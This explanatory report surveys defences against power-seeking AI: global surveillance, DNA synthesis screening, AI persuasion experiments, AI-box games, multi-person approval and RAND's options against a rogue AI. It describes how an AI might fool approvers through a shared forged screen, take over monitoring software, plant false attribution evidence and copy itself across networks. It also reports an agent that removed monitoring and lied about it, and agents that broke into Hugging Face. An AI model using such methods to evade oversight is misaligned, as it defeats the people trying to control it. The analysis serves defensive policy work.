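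Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software looks for signs that the wearer is preparing something forbidden. If the software finds any, a human officer reviews the recording and can speak to the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate images and hides identities until an investigation needs them, and other systems watch the officers.

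Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the entire world for less than 1% of global economic output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall, because it would also help with ordinary crime.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now, and the Orwellian names are deliberate. He argues that if a technology lets individuals devastate civilisation, and the world can neither prevent its development nor make sure nobody wants to use it, then extremely effective preventive policing may be the only protection left. Where states are the danger, he thinks the world would need strong global government instead, or as well. Even if he is right about the conditions, that is a reason for surveillance that people would have to weigh against its harms.

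The tags would also monitor only people. They might reveal someone installing chips in a rented office or collecting a parcel for an anonymous employer, but they wouldn't detect an AI agent that stays inside a data centre and uses stolen passwords. To defend against AI, the system would have to monitor computers as well, and the $140 estimate doesn't cover that.

### The civil liberties objection

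The obvious danger is abuse. A government with a record of everything its citizens do could find every critic, journalist and union organiser, and anyone who helps them. This danger exists even if the government that builds the system is not a dictatorship, because a later government could take the system over. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building such a system creates a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

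The harm could also be permanent. People have often overthrown bad rulers, or changed unjust laws, by organising where the authorities could not see them. A worldwide surveillance system might make that impossible, and with a single global government there would be no other country to flee to. Bostrom recognises this too, and adds that people who think everything they do is recorded may become more guarded and conventional.

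Mistakes would also harm innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would produce 800,000 false alarms daily among eight billion people. Someone who wore a tag for 80 years and never did anything wrong could expect a stranger to review their private life about three times.

Bostrom's main reply is a design he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks cryptography and careful institutions could make surveillance effective and fairly resistant to misuse, but he doesn't claim that governments would achieve this. The reply is weakest politically, because a powerful ruler who wants the full recordings may also be able to replace the independent parties.

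Scher and colleagues face a milder version of the objection, because their agreement tracks chips, training runs and researchers. They answer that the current course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research, and they suggest limits such as shared international control and narrow legal powers. This is a reasonable defence of inspecting large data centres, where few people have much privacy at stake. It is weaker for inspections of smaller computers, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close.

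The worst failure of a system meant to stop an AI from gaining power would be an AI taking control of it. People could not watch eight billion recordings, so software would decide what the officers see. An AI that controlled the software could hide its own helpers and locate anyone trying to shut it down. A small group of people with the same access could do the same. Requiring several parties to agree would help only if they had separate means of checking the recordings, because otherwise one compromised model could mislead them all. A chip register would be less useful to an intruder, since it would show where the large data centres are but not what everyone is doing.

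## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is a much smaller task than tracking every chip or person. It involves a few hundred companies that make genetic material to order, and it is meant to prevent one route to power, biological weapons.

An AI system might want a biological weapon to threaten or harm the people who could shut it down. It could work on a design by itself, but it would probably need people or companies to make the material because it can't do physical work itself.

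DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, usually written as letters. The order of the units encodes instructions for building proteins, which carry out most functions in living things. A scientist can send a provider a file of letters and receive the physical DNA by post. Researchers use this synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medical tests and treatments.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes how researchers looked for the best place to stop someone making a biological weapon. They compared more than 200 possibilities, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires it, and an order shows both who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals very little about the buyer's plans.

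AI companies try to prevent misuse at an earlier stage, before anyone orders DNA. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards do not restrict an open-weight model that someone has retrained, but a DNA provider can check an order regardless of which model or person wrote it.

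### How screening works

The provider first confirms the customer's identity. Software then compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches, the order normally goes ahead.

If something matches, a person reviews the order. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that providers should then check whether the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The reviewer may look at the customer's publications and employer, and check whether the customer is under sanctions. The provider can ship the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

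An order that matches a dangerous pathogen's sequence is weak evidence of bad intent. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that legitimate research often requires such sequences. A vaccine developer and an attacker could order the same one, so screening depends heavily on the reviewer's ability to tell them apart.

Checking customers is also the expensive part of screening because it has mostly been manual work, whereas free software can compare sequences. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. This could make screening affordable for small providers. However, an AI would then do much of the work of judging customers, and a more capable AI might be able to deceive it.

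### The 2025 test with AI-redesigned proteins

Comparing sequences works well when a dangerous protein resembles one already in the database. But a protein's function depends largely on the shape it folds into, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Scientists use AI design tools to find such sequences, for example when developing medicines.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft investigated whether these tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software would miss them. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that the tools could. They and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

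eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that researchers used AI to redesign 72 legally controlled proteins. They ran the resulting DNA sequences, more than 70,000 in all, through the screening software that providers use. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

| Stage | Share of redesigned sequences flagged |
|---|---|
| Before the updates, one of the tools | about 23% |
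| After the updates, average across tools | 72% |
| After the updates, average for the designs most likely to work | 97% |

The 97% figure matters most for safety, because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is harmless. However, the figure relies on computer predictions of which designs would work. The first row covers only one tool, so the table doesn't show how much the average improved.

The researchers worked privately with the tools' developers to fix the problem before publishing. This went much better than the repair of open-source software under Project Glasswing, where volunteers had to deal with thousands of separate flaws. Here, a few developers could update tools that many providers already used.

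Later evidence is fairly reassuring about current design tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. The study suggested that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated screening software without stopping the protein from working. Wittmann and colleagues also put four updated screening tools through a harder test. Two did well without further changes, one missed too much, and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of the last two improved. The detailed data are available only on request because they could help an attacker.

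### The limits of lists

The updates help against redesigned versions of known threats. Wittmann and colleagues expect that existing screening tools would be ineffective against a working AI-designed toxin with very little resemblance to any known protein, but they found that current design tools seem largely unable to produce one. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free automated screening system. It suggests that screening could keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but predicts that advances in protein design will gradually erode that protection.

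AI can already design more than single proteins. In September 2025, researchers published the first working virus genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, notes that existing methods could detect these genomes because they were similar enough to natural ones, but that current screening rules were not designed for what this work is likely to produce in future.

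One alternative is to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must satisfy physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, which are easier to assess than the more complicated ways a pathogen causes disease. As of July 2026, no function-based tool was ready for providers to use. Such a tool would also have to keep up with the AI systems that design the proteins, so the capability gap would remain a problem.

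Other defences that rely on lists have the same weakness. Antivirus software that looks for known malicious code can miss new malware, and a monitor that looks for familiar kinds of misbehaviour can miss an unfamiliar plan. Lists are still worth having, because most attackers use known methods, as they did in the AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026. But people can only list threats they have recognised, and a superintelligence might succeed without using any of those.

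An AI that designed a new biological weapon would still have to find out whether it worked. Biology is hard to predict with a computer, so the AI would probably need several rounds of experiments, each with its own orders, laboratory work and people who might notice something odd. A new weapon may therefore be harder to screen for but also harder to make. This protection would weaken if AI could predict biology well enough to skip most of the experiments.

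### The rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone receiving federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

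The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may still screen all their customers, but the policy does not require it. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NTI notes that NIST's work depends on available funding. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the private market.

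In October 2024, the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance on screening both customers and sequences. The European Union has proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that member states would audit providers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

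The United States buys roughly 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign providers have a reason to meet its screening standards. IFP describes a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### How many providers screen

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, just under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. The true share of providers that screen may be higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. The figure also counts small and large firms equally. Mehta and Hopkins say that major providers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent, so the share of orders screened is probably well above 10%.

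Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009. In a covert test cited by Zakaria and colleagues, nearly all the providers, including nearly all the consortium members tested, filled orders they should have questioned. IFP says that experts disputed the test's methods, but that several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate.

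Providers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster, while the benefit of preventing an attack goes mostly to other people. This is a good argument for making screening compulsory, and many providers agree. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for a law to require it. Companies that already screen would benefit commercially from such a law, because their competitors would have to pay for screening too.

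IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of providers to screen orders and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. In its modelling, low coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%.

A simplified calculation shows why reporting matters as well. Suppose 80% of providers screen, each screening provider catches 90% of dangerous orders, and a buyer chooses providers at random. The chance of catching any one dangerous order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If providers refuse the orders they catch but don't report them, and the buyer makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. If the first flagged order leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance of success falls to 28%.

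The calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know which providers screen. IFP wants to preserve this uncertainty, and compares it to the uncertainty created by LoJack, a tracking device hidden in cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. An AI's human helpers have reason to fear prison. The AI doesn't, but it might still avoid an order that could lead investigators to it.

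### Benchtop machines

Some laboratories can make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that produces it from a digital sequence. A provider then has no order to inspect, so the check has to happen in the machine. The new US policy requires new machines to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The proposed EU rules would also require machines to have screening functions.

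Many older DNA synthesis machines are already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the US policy does not cover them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in Science. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but does not require them to. IFP found nobody in the world working full-time on securing benchtop machines, although it considers this work a necessary part of its plan.

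If these machines become cheap and common, DNA could stop being much of a chokepoint. Governments would have to watch many laboratories instead of a few hundred companies, and the checks would depend on software that an AI might be able to hack. For now, long pieces of DNA are hard to make well, so specialist companies still do most of the work.

### Which other routes could people guard in this way?

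DNA screening is comparatively feasible because there are few suppliers. IFP counts about 200 providers of gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. DNA is also a physical product that usually takes days to make and ship, so a reviewer can stop a dangerous order before it leaves the company. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, involved no physical delivery that someone could have stopped.

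Few other routes have all these advantages:

| What an AI might seek | Few suppliers? | Time to review | Does the request reveal its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Yes | Days | Often |
| Nuclear material | Yes | Weeks or more | Usually |
| AI chips in bulk | Yes | Weeks or more | Rarely |
| Rented computing | No | Minutes | Rarely |
| Money | No | Seconds to days | Rarely |
| Access through hacking | No supplier | Little or none | No supplier to ask |

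The closest match to synthetic DNA is nuclear material, which governments already guard tightly. Large chip orders also come from few suppliers and take time to deliver, but a buyer who wants to train a dangerous model orders the same chips as everyone else. A chip seller therefore has to rely on checking the customer, while a DNA provider can also check the sequence ordered.

Customer checks are weak against human accomplices. A scientist at a respected laboratory could pass them while ordering on an AI's behalf, perhaps unknowingly. The sequence check would still apply, and good records could help investigators trace the order later, but neither would reliably stop a trusted person with a plausible explanation.

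Contract laboratories, which carry out experiments for paying clients, may be a better place to extend this kind of screening. An AI that cannot run physical experiments would need someone to test its designs, and laboratory staff can see both the client and the work, often over several weeks. They might also notice a danger that was not on any list, but only if they understood what they were making. They are less likely to understand it if an AI divides the work among several laboratories or if robots do most of it.

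## People as a route to power

A scientist who orders DNA on an AI's behalf can pass checks that would stop the AI. People can give an AI power in two ways. The AI can persuade or deceive them into doing something they would otherwise refuse, or they can hand over authority because the AI does useful work with it. Security measures can help against persuasion and deception, but they do much less about authority that people give willingly, because nobody is breaking a rule.

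### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

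The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
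|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A company could therefore limit an AI to short, slow messages whenever it asks someone to approve something dangerous. The models in this study would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, though, and a more capable model might need fewer words.

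Conversations with more factual claims moved opinions further whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy than after it had debunked one, although a later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs.

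In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by just under 7 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI was therefore roughly three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

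Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter a lot in a long election campaign, but much less when an AI needs someone to approve one request today.

### Persuasion in everyday use

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in survey experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But researchers arranged all of these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people when it has to wait for an opportunity.

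Researchers built a working chatbot, and 3,160 people, divided into three groups, used it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

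The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure based on three questions showed a small shift.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded, so the lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the result. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than 15 minutes of argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using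 it.

The study may understate what a determined persuader could do, because the researchers kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to use the chatbot regularly.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by repeatedly giving a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers become more political. This should work fairly well against a company that changes its chatbot for everyone, but it would probably miss an AI that manipulated only the one engineer whose help it needed.

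### Finding one willing person

An AI seeking power might need to persuade only one person with the right password, rather than change public opinion. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk an employee into breaking a rule when the employee might lose their job for it.

The AI would also have to find that person without alarming anyone else. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help if asked, one in 100 would report the request, and the rest would ignore it. If the AI approaches people at random, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. If only one in 1,000 would report it, the chance rises to 50%. Making it easy for staff to report strange requests may therefore protect a company more than training them to resist clever arguments. An AI that could tell in advance who was likely to help would have a better chance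 than an AI that approached people at random.

An AI that deceives people it has to keep working with also risks losing their trust. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This protects people only if they discover the deception. The OpenAI agent that removed monitoring in October told its user it had not, and a user who believed it would have had no reason to trust it less.

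### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, long before these experiments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used role-play to test whether an AI could talk its way past a guard. He was arguing with people who thought they could keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer and safely talk to it through a text link, so he offered to play the AI. In two games, the other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him for at least two hours and would receive money for keeping him in: $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out.

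Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a later player, Tuxedage, describes winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage recommends that the AI player prepare a script and use emotional manipulation, but says that the gatekeeper should normally win and that AI victories are rare.

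The games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players usually kept their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on anyone else. There were few games, the players were volunteers, and a gatekeeper who gave in had little to lose.

These games could also understate or overstate the danger. A human player is a poor substitute for a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's rules barred the AI player from offering real bribes, which an actual AI might offer. But the rules also left the decision to one gatekeeper, who could not consult friends or end the conversation early. A company guarding a dangerous system would not have to accept any of those conditions. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left that to others.

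The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage later wrote that, after a fair bit of thought, they no longer stood by the decision. A day's delay between approving a release and carrying it out might have prevented this one.

### Requiring several people to approve

A company can also require several people to approve a dangerous act, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for access to model weights. Armed forces have long used a similar rule for nuclear weapons.

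Suppose an AI can fool each approver with probability 0.3. If three people must approve, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. But if the AI makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 0.94. Software can send 100 requests in an afternoon, so the company has to limit the number of attempts. With a limit of five, the chance falls to about 0.13.

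Someone also has to notice the AI's failed attempts. If only one in ten led to an investigation that stopped the AI, and nothing else limited it, the AI would have about a 22% chance of succeeding before it was stopped. Approvers should therefore record and share the requests they refuse. Otherwise the AI can reword a refused request and take it to other people.

These figures are correct only if the approvers make independent mistakes, but a shared false belief can make them all wrong at once. Suppose that in one attempt out of five, the AI gets a forged test result onto a screen that all three approvers rely on, and they all approve. In the other four, it fools each approver independently with probability 0.125. The AI still fools any one approver 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so testing approvers individually would not reveal the problem. But the chance of fooling all three is now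 about 20% instead of 2.7%, and adding a fourth or fifth approver would hardly reduce it.

Approvers are more independent if they check different things. One could phone the person who supposedly made the request, another could inspect the machine, and a third could read the original records instead of an AI's summary. They should also decide before hearing one another's opinions, since a junior employee may defer to a senior one. An AI planning around several such people can't be sure how each will react, and researchers at RAND propose using this uncertainty as a defence.

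Approval takes time, so a company can practically require it for copying model weights but not for every command an agent runs. Someone has to choose which actions need approval, and an AI might achieve the same result as one of those actions through smaller ones that don't.

### Authority that people hand over

Approval rules depend on someone recognising that a request is dangerous, but an AI can gain authority through requests that look sensible. A company might let an agent read invoices, then prepare payments, and then make small ones itself. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, the company may eventually remove the spending limit. Each step saves money, and after a few years the agent controls most of the company's spending without having done anything unauthorised.

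Limiting an agent's permissions helps, but the people who set the limits often have a reason to loosen them. An agent that has to ask before each command is slow, and the engineer waiting for it may be able to give it wider access. Companies could make permissions expire unless someone renews them. This would at least force someone to reconsider them, although renewal could easily become a formality.

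Dependence can make authority hard to take back. The company in the example could still switch the agent off, but the clerks who used to do the work have left, and a week without payments might ruin the business. Gruetzemacher classifies this kind of problem as accidental loss of control, which can happen without any AI intending it. He describes people relying on AI systems for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or cannot collectively decide to shut the systems off. He also includes groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene when something fails.

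Applied to a whole society, this argument is known as gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could raise its money by taxing AI companies, and it would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Strikes would have little effect on employers that didn't need the strikers. Companies that grew rich from AI could also lobby for laws that encouraged more automation, which would weaken people's position further.

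This might not happen. People who own shares in AI companies, or who vote on how to tax them, could keep some power without working. Voters might also notice what they were losing and reserve certain decisions for humans. But the competitive pressure that Sotala describes among firms also applies to countries, so people could see the problem and still fail to stop it.

Monitoring could measure part of this trend. A government could require large organisations to report how many payments, hiring decisions or benefit claims an AI system decides without a person changing the result. A rising number would not show that anything had gone wrong, since the AI might be making good decisions. Someone would still have to decide how much authority is too much, and security staff have no special expertise in that.

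### Human control of military decisions

The pressure to hand over decisions to AI is especially strong in war, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Governments have responded mainly with promises. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting.

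Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Xi and President Donald Trump, who had just met in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, because it could allow an AI to carry out smaller attacks by itself.

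*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. The two governments had been more specific after an earlier summit that September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), a list from China's state news agency, includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but does not mention human control of military decisions.

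Without a written text, it is unclear what being "involved" requires. Suppose software proposes 200 targets a day and one officer spends ten hours reviewing them. The officer has three minutes for each target and may see only the evidence that the software selected. If the software is usually right, the officer will probably approve almost everything, so the software will effectively make most of the decisions even though a human is involved in every one.

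Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking depends on its software, which a country could change in the middle of a war. A written agreement could at least specify which decisions need a person, what evidence that person must see and how much time they must have. It could also require some of the evidence to come from sources that the AI does not control, so that the person has a real chance of noticing when the AI is wrong or trying to mislead them.

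## What could be done after an alarm

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can act on the alarm in time. An officer who notices that a military AI is misleading them still needs a way to stop it. Once staff decide to stop an AI in their company's own data centres, they can do so quickly. OpenAI, for example, can now halt its research jobs centrally. A developer has no such control over copies running on other people's computers. Authorities would have to find those copies, or cut off the power, chips or network connections they need.

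### Nuclear explosions in space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three options that could have global reach and that the US might manage alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would usually be better if authorities knew where the AI was.

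The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a burst of electromagnetic energy, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground that can destroy the electronics attached to them. Near its peak, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components.

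Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it to about a tenth, which would leave the same antenna with 50 volts. Large data centres may have particularly good shielding, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions, so an AI might be able to move copies of itself before the next one.

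The pulse might damage power grids more reliably than computers. A blackout would hurt the AI, but also the people trying to survive and fight back, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. It seems hardest to justify when authorities know where the AI is running, because they could cut the power there instead.

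### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would try to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating the copies it already has. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- Routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and other networks' monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.
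- Domain names. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central "root" servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical method. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
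- Physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Even a partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy at ten gigabits a second, but more than nine days at ten megabits a second. A short message between two copies would still arrive almost immediately at either speed, so a partial shutdown would hinder copying much more than coordination.

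Shutting down the internet would severely harm people, because banks, emergency services, armed forces and the systems that control factories and utilities all rely on it. A shutdown also would not remove the AI from any machine it is already on. Responders would have to do that separately, and organise the work without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into the machines where the rogue AI was running and delete it.

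Digital vermin would need to hack into new systems and rewrite themselves to survive there. They would ideally have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

The hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects this may be impossible, since the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose. The hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find machines and get past their defences.

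Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Since he wrote that in November 2025, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, which makes the hacking ability that both tools need much less speculative. There has been less progress on controlling AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so a government would have good reason to worry about what a hunter/killer AI might do during a crisis.

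He suggests that authorities could use AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a government that panicked and shut down the internet first might leave its hunter/killer AI unable to reach most of the infected machines.

### RAND's exercise and the problem of blame

All three options assume that authorities already know they are fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which the players did not know this at first. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with about 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

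In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

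Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

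The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the central problem became attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Participants also said they would favour more aggressive action if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. That could be disastrous if they blamed the wrong attacker, and a capable AI might plant evidence to cause that mistake.

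Participants identified "no-regret" options that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large coordinated shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and would have needed help from their manufacturers and operators, some of which were abroad.

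They also wanted backup systems for essential services, communications that the AI had not compromised, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 could help with the last of these.

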